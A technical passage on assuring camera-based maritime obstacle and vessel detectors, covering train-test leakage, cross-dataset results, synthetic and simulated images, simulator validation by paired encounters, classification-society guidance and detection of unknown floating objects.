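Video frames taken a few seconds apart are nearly identical. Liang and colleagues kept one frame every one to five seconds. At two nautical miles, a boat closing at 25 knots comes 64 metres nearer in five seconds, which changes its size in the image by less than 2%. If a developer shuffles such frames and puts 80% into training, 10% into validation (for choosing between versions) and 10% into testing, about 96% of the test frames will have an immediate neighbour in the training set, and the network can score well by memorising the boat. Liang and colleagues removed images that looked very similar and balanced their three sets by scene and target size, but they describe no rule that keeps all frames of one video in the same set.

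Varga and colleagues cut each drone video into three consecutive parts, one for each set, and kept every tenth frame. This separates neighbouring frames, but the same boats and the same water can still appear in all three sets. Žust and colleagues kept each sequence within a single set, tried many random divisions, and chose the one in which the sets were most alike in resolution, reflections and type of scene.

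Software can look for the remaining near-copies by reducing each image to a list of numbers and measuring how similar the lists are. *Multi-label Video Classification for Underwater Ship Inspection* (2023) left out 332 of 1,893 hull images because their similarity to others reached 0.90 on a scale where identical images score 1. A developer working on situational awareness would have to choose a different threshold, since two images of empty sea from different oceans may be more alike than two images of the same hull.

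Assigning whole videos to either the training or the test set does not help if all of them come from one harbour. The network can learn that harbour's breakwater, cranes and moored boats, and the daily ferry may appear in both sets. A stricter split holds back entire harbours, seasons and ships for testing, and uses AIS identity numbers to check that no vessel is in both sets. The test set also has to be broad. *Real-Time Fusion of Visual and Chart Data for Enhanced Maritime Vision* (2025) uses 47 videos from the American east coast for training and validation, and a single video for testing. That suits a comparison of tracking methods, but one video is little evidence of how a network will perform in other light and other waters.

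Unlabelled small objects distort both training and testing. *ABOships-PLUS*, a revision of ABOShips, leaves out objects below a size limit printed as "16^2x16^2 pixels", which probably means 16 by 16. A network trained on these labels learns to treat a distant boat as water, and testing on them leaves out the hardest targets. If a detector finds 630 of 700 larger boats and 60 of 300 tiny ones, its recall is 69%, but with the tiny boats unlabelled the measured recall will be 90%.

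The best network on WUTDet had an average precision of 72.9% in fog and 71.9% in normal conditions. The score in fog was probably higher because the annotators could mark only the ships they could see in the picture, so a ship hidden by fog did not count as a miss. To measure performance in fog, the tester needs a list of true targets from radar, AIS or boats with satellite receivers.

Annotators also make mistakes and disagree with each other. *ABOShips* traced most discrepancies to different readings of the label definitions, and then had the images relabelled under refined definitions. Žust and colleagues trained networks on their data and found errors in 210 images by inspecting where predictions and labels conflicted. A manual check of every obstacle then found about 3,600 more. This difference is a reason not to rely on a network to audit the labels it was trained on, since a boat missed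 by both the labels and the network produces no conflict to inspect.

The last error is to choose test images, or the final network, after seeing results. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions that each truly miss 10% of encounters, and tests them all on the same 100 encounters. If their misses are unrelated, the best version will miss only about five by luck. Dropping "unsuitable" images or rare classes after a bad result also makes the network look better than it is. Later users of the Singapore data found no kayaks or swimmers in one published training split, and removed swimmers from the classes. The remedy is to finalize the test set before training starts and give it to someone outside the development team. Žust and colleagues published their test images but kept the labels on a server that scores each entry.

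### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Testing on a dataset that someone else collected shows how much of a model's score depends on the waters it was trained on. Liang and colleagues built Ship-GEN, a test set of 3,276 images. It combines part of the WUTDet test set, part of the test set of WaterScenes, which has camera and radar data, and the whole test set of WSODD, a smaller collection of water-surface images. The table gives average precision in percent, averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

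| Network | Trained and tested on WUTDet | Trained on WUTDet, tested on Ship-GEN | Trained on WSODD, tested on Ship-GEN | Trained on WaterScenes, tested on Ship-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEIM-D-FINE-S (transformer) | 71.8 | 46.3 | 31.9 | 25.4 |
| RT-DETR (transformer) | 65.9 | 45.2 | 36.3 | 28.8 |
| YOLOX-S (convolutional) | 67.6 | 42.2 | 28.7 | 22.2 |
| Mamba YOLO-M (state-space model) | 63.5 | 37.9 | 24.8 | 23.5 |

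The networks trained on WUTDet lost between 21 and 26 points on Ship-GEN. The true drop is probably larger, because Ship-GEN includes some images from WUTDet. Liang and colleagues take the higher scores after training on WUTDet rather than WSODD as evidence of WUTDet's broader coverage. Size may explain part of the advantage, since WUTDet has over 80,000 training images and WSODD has fewer than 7,500 images in all.

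A drop in accuracy on a new dataset combines the effects of different-looking images and different labelling rules. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) recommends separating the two before drawing conclusions. Datasets also share few object classes, according to *A comprehensive review of datasets and deep learning techniques for vision* (2024). Liang and colleagues removed part of the problem by deleting every box that was not a ship and giving the rest one label. Differences in how tightly people draw boxes remain, and strict overlap thresholds penalise them.

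The scores by ship size suggest that differences between image sets matter. DEIM-D-FINE-S lost 12 points on small ships but 39 on large ones, and distance cannot explain the loss on large ships. RT-DETR scored higher on large ships after training on WSODD (55.3) than after training on WUTDet (51.1), but much lower on small ones (7.5 against 36.2). A developer who needs to detect both small and large ships should train on both kinds of image. For assurance, a count of missed encounters in a new harbour would be more useful than any of these scores.

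### What Bureau Veritas and DNV ask of the data

Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (guidance note NI692, 2025) gives the most specific guidance from a classification society. Its recommendations cover machine learning in general. It recommends recording each dataset's source, the reason for choosing it, the rights to use it, its size and dates, any earlier processing and its known biases. Training data should represent real operating conditions "as far as possible", and developers should not select only data that support a desired result. People with suitable expertise should label the data, with reviews and cross-checks.

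The developer should state and justify the purpose, method and acceptance threshold of each preprocessing step. As far as practicable, images on board should go through the same steps as the training images, because a change in how software shrinks a frame can erase a boat five pixels long. The bias assessment should name each bias, the method used to find it, its cause and consequence, the measures against it and the people informed. A new operating environment or a marked fall in performance may require a fresh assessment.

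NI692 sets no number of images or encounters and prescribes no grid, but a developer can use a grid to answer most of these requests. Its rule against leakage bars the training set from sharing "instances" with the other sets, which is too loose for video. A developer could count two frames a second apart as different instances and put them in different sets. This would satisfy the wording of the rule but still leak data. The note's sample record, for a navigation system with cameras on the ship, lists an unrepresentative dataset, because the images were chosen for ship detection in remote sensing and were taken from above by satellites or aircraft. The record does flag that most of the data come from daylight. The note also identifies a conflict of interest when the supplier of the data takes part in evaluating the model, and suggests a review by an independent team.

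DNV's *Assurance of data quality management* (2023), recommended practice DNV-RP-0497, focuses more on the organisation than on the images. It provides a framework for measuring data against criteria the user sets, another for measuring the organisation's ability to maintain quality, and a risk analysis for deciding what to fix first. It applies to any industrial data and does not explain how to check quality in a particular context, so the developer of a lookout detector has to supply the criteria.

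DNV's article *Building trust in data for AI* divides data quality into syntactic, semantic and pragmatic quality. For a detector, syntactic quality could mean that every file opens, every box lies inside its image and all time stamps share a format. Software can check this almost completely. Semantic quality would mean that each box marked "kayak" contains a kayak and that no visible kayak lacks a box. A second team of annotators can estimate this from a sample. Pragmatic quality is fitness for the intended use, which for a detector means coverage of the grid. Checking this requires a comparison with the ship's operating limits. DNV adds that the criteria may have to change when the use changes. Moving the same detector from a harbour ferry to a coastal tanker would be such a change.

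### Rare targets and images from ships in service

Kayaks, swimmers and logs rarely appear by chance, so the direct way to collect images of them is to stage encounters. Developers can use hired boats and floating manikins, put a satellite navigation receiver on each target, and repeat each run at dusk, at night and in the roughest water that is safe. Staged runs have their own bias, because the same red kayak may appear in every one. Using several craft and colours, and different sites for training and testing, reduces this bias.

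Searching existing video is cheaper than recording new footage. Žust and colleagues searched online for videos with phrases such as "polar kayaking" and "night-time boat ride", chosen to find scenes that older datasets lacked. Oversampling shows the network the few rare images more often during training. This gives those images more weight but adds no new examples of rare objects such as kayaks, and neither does flipping or cropping the images. Synthetic images can help fill gaps in training, but using them as evidence raises separate questions.

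Results on rare classes also vary more from one detector to another. *1st Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2023* (2022) describes a contest on drone images in which average precision across the entries ranged from 0.64 to 0.80 for boats and from 0.08 to 0.50 for life-saving appliances, such as life jackets. The choice of network and training method therefore matters most for rare targets, where a developer has the least data for comparing the options.

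Ships in service can supply hard examples continuously, but nobody can label all they record. Nine cameras at 25 frames a second produce over 19 million frames a day. Active selection means that software keeps only the recordings most likely to teach the network something. Useful triggers include:

- a radar or AIS target that the cameras should see but do not report
- a detection that appears and vanishes repeatedly, or whose score stays near the threshold
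- conditions that match an under-filled cell, such as night with waves above 1.25 metres
- a button that the officer presses after seeing something the system missed

Žust and colleagues applied a similar idea to recorded video. They ran an existing network on it, looked for obstacles the network had missed and reflections it had marked as obstacles, and added the frames with these errors to the dataset.

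These triggers miss any object that no sensor or person noticed, such as a waterlogged container passing at night. Annotators may find some of these objects in a small random sample, for example one minute of video from every hour. The sample also represents ordinary conditions more fairly, because images chosen because the detector failed make its miss rate look far worse than it is. The triggered recordings should therefore go into training. Random samples and staged runs from other ships and harbours can go into the test set, which must stay untouched until the final version of the detector is ready.

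## Using synthetic and simulated images

Synthetic images can fill cells of the coverage grid for which no real footage exists, such as a kayak at night in rough water. A developer can use them to train or test a detector, but images used for testing must meet a much higher standard. A test on real images will reveal problems caused by poor training images. If simulated encounters replace that test, a flaw in the simulation can go unnoticed, so the developer must first show that the detector makes the same errors in simulation as at sea.

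### Rendering scenes in a game engine

A game engine renders images from 3D models of boats, a moving water surface and a light source. *Leveraging synthetic imagery for collision-at-sea avoidance* (2019) describes a million images made this way of ten vessel classes under different sea states and sun positions, with sensor noise, spray and salt on the lens. A notebook computer produced 100,000 of them an hour.

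The labels come from the scene data. *SimuShips* (Raza, Prokopova and colleagues, 2022) takes a second copy of each picture from the simulator, in which flat colours mark the objects, and draws a box round each patch of colour. *MMUSV-Sim* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) calculates each box from the vessel's position and shape. Boxes calculated from geometry alone also surround boats hidden by a wave or fog. The developer should remove these boxes from the training data, because they teach the network to report boats in empty water. They are useful in testing, because a hidden boat then counts as a miss.

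Waves take more work to simulate. *ASTRA* (Lazouski, Sheltraw and colleagues, 2026) adds up 1,000 wave components with random phases, using a standard formula to set the energy of each from the wind speed and the distance over which the wind has blown. The software then calculates how much of the hull is under water and moves the boat accordingly, so the camera tilts with the waves in the picture. The user sets the overall wave height by hand, so a developer has to measure the simulated surface to fill a cell for 1.25-metre waves. Li and colleagues more simply add artificial roll and pitch to each vessel. This tilts the horizon, but not necessarily in step with the visible waves, which could mislead a detector that combines several frames.

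If a simulated sea surface has a single height at every point, its waves cannot curl over and break. Foam, spray and wakes need separate models, and a scene without them gives the detector fewer chances to raise a false alarm. Other common errors are reflections that are too smooth, a hull that meets the water in a sharp line, and images that lack the noise a real sensor produces in dim light.

### Pasting boats into real pictures

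Pasting a boat into a real photograph keeps the real sea, sky and camera noise and changes only a small area. *PyGemini* (2025) renders a 3D boat model to get its outline, then uses an image generator to paint a new boat inside that outline on a real photograph. The outline also serves as the label.

Errors typically occur at the edge of the pasted area. The boat may lack a reflection or a wake, or the sun may light it from the wrong side. Its size may also be wrong for its position. For a camera 15 metres up with 70 pixels per degree, the waterline of a boat one nautical mile away lies about 24 pixels below the horizon, and at two miles about 9. If the software draws a ten-metre boat at its one-mile size in the two-mile position, the boat will look 20 metres long. A developer can prevent this by calculating the size from the position. A sharp or blurred seam is harder to remove, and the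 network may learn to recognise the seam instead of the boat.

### Generating and altering pictures with diffusion models

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise step by step, usually guided by a text description. In *Neptune-X*, the guidance also includes a box for each object and a mask for the water, and the boxes become the labels. These labels are less reliable than those of rendered images, because the model may leave a box empty or add an unrequested boat. It also sometimes draws ships floating in mid-air. A detector run on the Neptune-X images had an average precision of only 17% when measured against the requested boxes, although this beat the 13% of the next-best generator. The developers filter out images whose boxes hold the wrong object, but this does not catch extra boats outside the boxes.

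Diffusion models also generate common objects better than rare ones. *Domain Adaptation from Generated Multi-Weather Images for Unsupervised Maritime Object Classification* (2025) had to use real sample images to guide the generation of barges and tugs because the model did not cover them.

An altered photograph keeps the labels of the original. In *MariData*, Henriksson, Asadi and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn daytime scenes into fog, sunset and night. The fog and sunset pictures kept the structure of the scene well. The night model added city lights and their reflections to the open sea, because most of its 703 night photographs showed lit harbours and coasts. It also turned a small boat into a dark spot, although a real boat should show lights at night. The team dropped storms because the storm photographs varied too much, so this method does not supply the missing rough-sea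 images.

The models worked on images 286 pixels across, and shrinking a ship's camera frame to that width would erase most distant boats. The fog setting is a number between 0 and 1 that blends the original picture with the altered one. It does not correspond to a visibility in miles, so nobody can tell which of the grid's visibility cells an image belongs to.

### Results on real test images

The table gives average precision in percent, at an overlap of 0.5, on real photographs. For MMUSV-Sim, "without" means the network first trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and "with" means it first trained on simulated sea images instead.

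| Synthetic images | Detector | Real images used for training | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimuShips, rendered | YOLOv5 | 80% of ABOShips | 61.4 | 61.8 |
| Neptune-X, 10,000 generated | YOLOv10 | 7,140 from several datasets | 61.1 | 65.5 |
| MMUSV-Sim, rendered | YOLOv8 | 1% of the Singapore Maritime Dataset | 95.9 | 96.6 |
| MMUSV-Sim, rendered | YOLOv8 | 1% of SeaShips | 84.4 | 72.4 |
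| MMUSV-Sim, rendered | YOLOv8 | All SeaShips training images | 99.3 | 99.4 |

Raza and colleagues report that simulated images improved recall by 2.9%, from 0.561 to 0.577, but reduced precision from 0.698 to 0.674. For boats alone, these rates amount to about 95 more found out of 6,776 and about 400 more false boxes. Average precision hardly changed, so lowering the original detector's confidence threshold might have had much the same effect.

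The gain in *Neptune-X* is more convincing, because two other YOLO versions improved by similar amounts. Adding 5,000 generated images that were difficult for the detector worked about as well as adding 10,000 at random, and the benefit levelled off between 10,000 and 20,000 images. YOLOv11 improved in every object class, including people. However, the dataset mixes views from shore, ships and aircraft, so the result is weak evidence about detecting a swimmer ahead of a ship.

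On SeaShips, simulated images were a much worse starting point than everyday photographs when few real images were available, which is when a developer most needs help. The difference disappeared with more real images. The Singapore result leaves little room for improvement, and a score of 96% after training on 1% of the images suggests that the test images closely resemble the training images.

Synthetic images alone can be enough to train a detector for a single known object. *SeaDroneSim* (2022) reached a mean average precision of 71% for a small underwater robot in drone images, after training only on renderings of the robot's 3D model. *Small Target Detection for Search and Rescue Operations using Distributed Deep Learning* (2019) used the military video game ARMA3 to make training images of people overboard, in which distant targets cover 5 to 30 pixels. Kayaks and swimmers vary far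 more than a single known object, so developers should use real encounters to compare detectors trained with and without synthetic images, separately for each type of target, and keep the synthetic images only where they help.

### Simulated thermal, lidar and radar data

Simulated data have helped most with lidar. Li and colleagues trained a lidar detector on real scans from the SeePerSea dataset, with and without pretraining on simulated scans. Pretraining raised average precision from 55% to 77%, and from 7% to 38% when only a tenth of the real scans were used. Lidar records shape and distance but not colour or sunlight, which probably makes its data easier to simulate. The baseline was also easier to beat because it started from random weights instead of being pretrained on other real data.

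Simulated radar often leaves out what makes small boats hard to detect. *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)* (2025) imitates a marine radar with a modified lidar model, and the radar in MMUSV-Sim traces rays to find which objects are in view. Such models can show that an island blocks the view of a ship, but without an added model of echo strength and clutter, they cannot show whether a kayak's echo stands out from the waves. Simulated radar is better suited to testing tracking software, as *Validation of Radar Image Tracking Algorithms with Simulated Data* does with synthetic radar pictures.

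Thermal images have the least support. Of the six maritime simulators that Li and colleagues compare, only Stonefish includes a thermal camera. A thermal renderer needs the temperature of every surface, including wet ones, and the sky's reflection in each wave. The life raft in the Gulf of Gdańsk differed from the sea by as little as 1.4 °C, so a one-degree error in the simulation could remove most of the contrast or nearly double it.

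### When simulation serves as evidence

SimuShips shows that a simulated test can greatly underestimate how well a detector works on real images. Its simulator reproduces a boat route from Turku, the city where the real ABOShips images were taken. YOLOv5 trained only on the real images found 56% of the objects in real test images and 27% of those in simulated ones. A developer who had tested it only in simulation would have rejected it because of the lower figure. If a simulated test instead overestimated performance, an unsafe detector could be installed on a ship.

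*A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022) compared real and simulated pictures of traffic cones in a laboratory. A network trained on real pictures performed almost equally on both, while one trained on simulated pictures did not. The developer therefore has to validate a simulator for each detector it is used with, and again after the detector is retrained.

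Similar average scores on real and simulated images are not enough to validate a simulation. Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues (2024), in *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, describe two large sets of road images, one real and one simulated. Bad weather lowered detection scores in similar ways in both, but detectors did best under overcast skies in the real set and in clear weather in the simulated one. In their own experiments with road traffic, simulation could approximate real performance, but it remained difficult to establish that it represented reality. They also excluded vehicles less than 15 pixels wide or high from one comparison, and many boats appear smaller than that in a ship's camera at the required range.

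### Comparing misses pair by pair

A developer can test a simulator by reproducing real recordings in it:

1. Record real encounters across the conditions that the claim will cover, and measure the boat's track, light, visibility, wave height and camera motion.
2. Rebuild each encounter with the same type of boat, track, sun position and camera. The individual waves will differ, so match their height and length, and repeat the run with several random seas to see how much depends on luck.
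3. Run the same version of the detector, at the same threshold, on both members of each pair. Sort the pairs into found in both, missed in both, found only in reality and found only in simulation.
4. Adjust the simulator on some of the recordings and count the final results on the others.
5. State the measured range of conditions over which the pairs agree, and make no claim outside it.

Boats that the detector finds in simulation but misses in reality are the dangerous group. In *Modularized simulation to manage complex systems throughout the lifetime*, Eisinger, Rostock and colleagues at DNV (2025) call this risk "the model fooling the user". Comparing only the miss rates can hide it. If the detector misses 12 boats in reality and 12 different boats in simulation, the two rates are identical, but the simulation has predicted none of the real misses.

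A single agreement rate can also make a simulator look more faithful than it is. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) rebuilt 53 simulated scenes in a real car and found that the model was right in both versions or wrong in both for 89% of the features compared. By comparison, if a detector finds 90% of boats in each version, its results will agree 82% of the time even if its misses are unrelated.

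Even when a detector misses the same boats in real and simulated images, the causes can differ. It might also recognise a real boat by its hull and a simulated one by an unnaturally bright wake. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tested ten image generators on paired road scenes and found that neither visual similarity nor matching outputs reliably showed whether three perception systems had relied on the same evidence. A developer can check a sample of pairs by covering the hull, the wake and the reflection in turn and seeing which change makes the detection disappear.

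For lidar, Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Zero Domain Gap*, use paired scenes to measure how a self-driving system's behaviour differs between real and simulated data. At sea, *Hellinger Metrics for Validating High Fidelity Simulators Using Target Tracking* (2023) compares a tracker's output on real and synthetic lidar scans. Bathmann and Hahn (2026), in *LiDAR Co-Simulation for Maritime Assistance System V&V*, moved a virtual ship through a simulated lock in step with the real research vessel *Sally*. Their trial shows that the simulation can stay synchronised with a ship's navigation data, but it includes no real lidar scans for comparison.

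### An example by day and by night

In a hypothetical example, a developer records 120 encounters with small motorboats by day and 120 by night, and rebuilds them all in simulation.

| | Found in both | Missed in both | Found only in simulation | Found only in reality | Real miss rate | Simulated miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 104 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 10.8% | 10.0% |
| Night | 70 | 6 | 34 | 10 | 33.3% | 13.3% |

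By day, the detector's results on real and simulated images agree in 113 of 120 pairs, and the simulation reproduces 9 of the 13 real misses. At night, the detector misses 40 real boats, and the simulation predicts only 6 of those misses. Pooling the day and night pairs would give 79% agreement and hide how poorly the simulation predicts misses at night.

The developer finds shore lights behind most of the boats in the 34 night pairs. The simulator draws each boat's lamp as a bright, steady patch, while in the recordings waves hide the lamp and sensor noise surrounds it. Correcting the lamps and the noise may solve the problem, but the developer needs new night recordings to prove it. If the developer used the same 120 pairs to declare the simulation valid for nights without shore lights, they would be choosing the claim to fit the result. Until the new recordings exist, the developer can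 use the simulated night images for training, but the evidence for night conditions must come from sea trials.

The daytime claim is also limited to small motorboats and to the light levels recorded. If the darkest daytime recording was at 2,000 lux, the claim doesn't extend below that level, even if the detector's operating limit is 400 lux. *Comprehensive Assessment of LiDAR Evaluation Metrics* (2025) makes the general point for automated driving that a virtual test environment should closely mimic the operational design domain.

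The pairs also limit how low a miss rate the simulation can support. Every real miss is either a boat also missed in simulation or a boat found only in simulation, so the real miss rate cannot exceed the simulated rate plus the share of boats found only in simulation. That share is 4 in 120 here, but with so few pairs it could be as high as about 7.5%. If 10,000 new simulated daytime encounters gave a miss rate of 10%, the real rate could still be as high as about 17.5%. To support a miss rate of 1%, the developer would need several hundred pairs with almost no boats found only in simulation, and that many real encounters would nearly be enough to support the claim without simulation. Simulation is more useful for finding weak conditions, comparing versions and deciding what to film next.

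### What DNV-RP-0513 asks

DNV's *Assurance of simulation models* (2021), recommended practice DNV-RP-0513, is a framework for deciding how far to trust a simulation in a given use. It covers models built from first principles, such as the physics of waves and light, and leaves data-driven models to DNV-RP-0510. A simulator that renders a scene and then uses a diffusion model to make it look more realistic therefore needs both documents.

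The work starts with the risk of the intended use. DNV's *Accuracy and assurance in co-simulations*, a slide presentation, shows how the severity of a wrong result and the uncertainty about the model together set the confidence level that the model must reach:

| Uncertainty that the model represents reality | Minor | Significant | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 3 | 4 | Not trusted |
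| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Uncertainty is higher when the model is large, complex or new, when the subject is poorly understood, and when the input data are inaccurate. Eisinger and colleagues prefer these factors to a probability because they consider it impossible to estimate how likely a simulation model is to fail. In the example, using the night simulation to show that a ship will not run down a small boat would fall under "not trusted". Using it to choose which scenes to film would need a level of only about 2, since a mistake would waste some filming time.

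A higher level requires more checks on both the supplier and the model. The user first compares the supplier's maturity with the required level. This can be difficult with commercial ship simulators, whose sensor models Bathmann and Hahn describe as black boxes. Eisinger and colleagues would judge such models mostly by their outputs and, where the risk is high, have an independent party assess the supplier in detail.

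The checks on the model have three parts:

- Qualification asks whether the planned model suits its purpose. A plan without foam or sensor noise would fail here if the purpose is to count false alarms.
- Verification asks whether the software does what the plan specifies. Lazouski and colleagues did this when they compared their simulated waves with the intended spectrum, and they make no claim that their boat's motion matches a real one.
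- Validation compares the model with reality, which for a detector means the paired encounters.

DNV-RP-0513 does not prescribe a test for camera images in its stated scope, so the developer has to propose the pairs, the limits and the permitted disagreement. The American classification society ABS (2024) similarly offers a framework that users adapt to how critical the simulation is. DNV also requires the written specification to state how the model reports that it is operating outside its qualified range. The simulator in the example could attach a warning to every result from a scene darker than 2,000 lux.

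## Detecting obstacles the model was not trained on

Training images, whether real or synthetic, cannot cover every floating object a ship might meet. For example, a 12-metre shipping container might float with half a metre of its side above the water, and the detector might have no class for containers. At 500 metres, a camera with 70 pixels per degree records the exposed side as a strip about 96 pixels long and four high. A person studying the image would probably notice the strip, but the detector may report nothing. A ship travelling at 15 knots would reach the container in 65 seconds.

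### Why the detector reports open water

A detector is trained to give low scores to everything outside the boxes that annotators drew. This background includes waves, foam and shoreline, as well as any object the annotators left unmarked. If a container drifts through the training video without a box, the network learns to ignore containers. On board, a container then gets low scores as a ship, a sailing boat and a buoy, so the score threshold removes its box and the output is the same as for empty sea.

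The detector may also give the container a high score for the wrong class. *OSAD* (2024), which deals with unfamiliar aircraft in radar images, cites research showing that most detectors are overconfident when they assign an unknown object to a known class. For a lookout, this is better than missing the container, because the officer still gets a warning. But the wrong class can cause problems later, for example if the tracking software expects a "boat" to keep moving.

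Detectors can perform much worse in unfamiliar settings. For *CANSURF*, Aljundi, Moosa and colleagues (2026) filmed aluminium drinks cans floating up to 13 metres away, mostly in swimming pools. A YOLO detector trained on 4,000 ordinary photographs of cans, none of them afloat, found 4% of the floating cans. The same type of network found 90% after training on floating cans. The 90% figure is probably too high because frames from the same videos were in both the training and validation sets, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Both networks were trained to detect cans, so training a detector on a class of object does not guarantee that it will find those objects in water.

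### Labelling everything that is not water

Semantic segmentation can detect an obstacle without identifying its type. The network labels every pixel in an image as water, sky or obstacle. Software then joins neighbouring obstacle pixels into patches and treats each patch surrounded by water as one object. The patch's position gives the bearing, and the distance from its lower edge to the horizon gives the range. For a camera 15 metres up, the waterline of a floating container 500 metres away lies about 120 pixels below the horizon.

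WaSR, introduced in *A water-obstacle separation and refinement network for unmanned surface vehicles* (2020), made this approach practical at about ten images a second. Its training adds a penalty that pushes apart the network's internal values for water and obstacles. According to *Learning with Weak Annotations for Robust Maritime Obstacle Detection* (2022), this halved false detections. *Temporal Context for Robust Maritime Obstacle Detection* (2022) introduced WaSR-T, which also uses earlier video frames because a single image of a reflection can be ambiguous.

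Both networks once led the MODS benchmark. *1st Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2023* describes how an expert recorded the benchmark's images by steering a small boat straight at obstacles or close past them. For piers and shores, annotators marked only the line where the obstacle meets the water, because an error in the upper part of a pier does not affect navigation.

The newer LaRS benchmark, by Žust and colleagues, uses the MODS scoring rule. An obstacle counts as detected if the network labels more than 70% of its pixels correctly, and each separate patch of water that the network labels as obstacle counts as one false alarm. The table gives results in percent for moving or floating obstacles. F1 combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high.

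| Network | Year of result | Precision | Recall | F1 | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaSR | 2023 | 59.9 | 63.4 | 61.6 | 16.5 |
| WaSR-T | 2023 | 59.7 | 64.7 | 62.1 | 11.1 |
| KNet | 2023 | 67.6 | 80.4 | 73.4 | 4.2 |
| WaterFormer | 2025 | 81.6 | 88.0 | 84.7 | 1.7 |
| RSOS-Net, small on-board computer | 2025 | 66.4 | 67.9 | 67.1 | 85.1 |
| DSOS-Net, small on-board computer | 2026 | 62.6 | 69.7 | 66.0 | 66.5 |

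The first three results come from Žust and colleagues. The 2025 results are from Kiefer, Žust and colleagues (2025), in *3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025*, and the last is from the 2026 contest. The speeds are not directly comparable, because the first four networks ran on powerful graphics cards. WaterFormer is still fast enough for a ship, because one graphics card would need 5.3 seconds to process a frame from each of nine cameras, and a ship at 15 knots covers 41 metres in that time.

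A network that labelled the whole image as obstacle could still get a high F1 score, because it would find every obstacle and raise only one false alarm per image. The contests therefore multiply F1 by a measure of how well the network labels all pixels.

### Whether segmentation solves the problem

Water varies less than the things that float on it, so a segmentation network that has learned to recognize water well should classify everything else as not water. The LaRS benchmark scores do not test this, because the training and test images share the same eight classes of floating or moving obstacle, mostly boats, including a class called "other". WaterFormer's recall of 88% therefore measures how well it detects familiar kinds of object.

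Žust and colleagues came closer to a test when they trained KNet on an older collection of sea images, MaSTr1325, and tested it on LaRS, which also includes lakes and rivers. Recall fell from 80% to 70% and precision from 68% to 28%, or about five false alarms for every two correct detections. The unfamiliar water mainly added false alarms. Most of the obstacles were still boats, so this result is weak evidence of how often a network labels an unfamiliar object as water.

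That error is likely because the network also learns the water class from examples. It classifies the container using a boundary between water and obstacles learned from its training images, and a dark steel edge can look like the front of a wave. The container's small size makes the error more likely. Its 384 pixels are about 0.005% of a 3,840 by 2,160 image, and training that weights every pixel equally hardly penalises labelling an obstacle that small as water.

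Shrinking the image can erase the container, as it does distant boats. At the 768-pixel image width used in the contest for small on-board computers, the strip is 19 pixels long and less than one pixel high. *The 2nd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2024* (2023) attributes the weaker results on such computers mainly to low resolution, and finds a much smaller gap for large obstacles. Full resolution does not remove the problem. Žust and colleagues found that networks often labelled buoys, swimmers and animals as water. Two years later, the 2025 contest report still listed tiny objects and ambiguous appearances as open issues, although WaterFormer did much better than competing methods on very small obstacles.

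A segmentation model can therefore detect a container without having been trained on containers, but not reliably. It is most likely to detect large objects that stand out clearly from the sea, and least likely to detect low, dark ones.

Treating anything except water as an obstacle also produces alarms for things a ship can ignore. With only three labels, the software cannot distinguish a gull sitting on the water, a patch of weed or a band of foam from a container. Žust and colleagues found that networks handled sun glitter, fog and wakes fairly well but performed worst with rain, dirty lenses, and plants or debris in the water. Strong reflections and darkness also lowered the scores substantially.

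Reflections cause false alarms in box detectors as well. Ekenel (2024), in *Impact of Surface Reflections in Maritime Obstacle Detection*, tested eight detectors on 152 photographs of boats and on copies with the reflections painted out. Removing the reflections raised average precision by 1 to 10 percentage points in seven of the detectors. Ekenel also tried a filter that moves each box upwards in the image and deletes it if the detector's confidence is higher there, since a real boat sits above its reflection. The filter removed 35% of the false boxes and lost 8 of 483 correctly detected boats.

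The filter still left about 60 false boxes per photograph, because Ekenel applied almost no confidence threshold to keep recall high. A threshold of 0.3 cut the false boxes from 14,120 to 344 but lost 55 boats. The filter might also delete debris, such as a container floating in front of a moored ship, because the container lies directly below the ship in the image, where a reflection would be.

### Scoring an object of no known class

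An open-set detector has an "unknown object" output alongside its known classes. It first proposes regions that look like objects of any kind, then scores each region against the known classes. If a region fits none of them, the detector reports it as unknown.

The second step needs an out-of-distribution score, a number that shows how poorly something matches the training data. A widely used one is the energy score:

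E = −ln(exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + … + exp(f_K))

Here f₁ to f_K are the network's raw scores for the K known classes, before conversion to percentages. One high raw score is enough to make the energy strongly negative. If all the scores are low, the energy is closer to zero or positive. In this invented example, a detector has four classes:

| Region | Raw scores (ship, motorboat, sailing boat, buoy) | Percentage for "ship" | Energy |
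|---|---|---|---|
| Real ship | 9, 5, 5, 4 | 96% | −9.0 |
| Container | 2, −2, −2, −3 | 96% | −2.0 |

The usual conversion to percentages depends only on the differences between class scores, so subtracting seven from every raw score changes nothing. The container is classified as a ship with 96% confidence because it resembles the other classes even less. The energy still reflects how poorly the container matches every class. A developer could set the threshold at the value that 95% of known vessels fall below, perhaps −6, and label anything above it unknown. The calculation uses scores the network has already produced, so it adds almost no delay.

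The energy score helps to separate known objects from unknown ones, but it may not separate unknown objects from the sea. A wave crest also matches none of the classes and may have an energy of −2, just like the container. The first step has to separate objects from sea, and it too depends on training. If that step does not propose the container as a region, no score can recover it. By contrast, labelling a real ship as unknown does little harm, provided the system still reports it.

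*OSAD* describes one energy-based detector that needs labelled examples of unknown objects, which defeats the purpose. It also notes that unknown objects may belong to many categories, so a single "unknown" class describes them poorly. Another method it cites estimates uncertainty with dropout, by switching off random parts of the network, repeating the calculation and measuring how much the answers vary. Ten repetitions take up to ten times the computing. Because *OSAD* concerns aircraft, its results do not show how often any of these methods would detect a container at sea.

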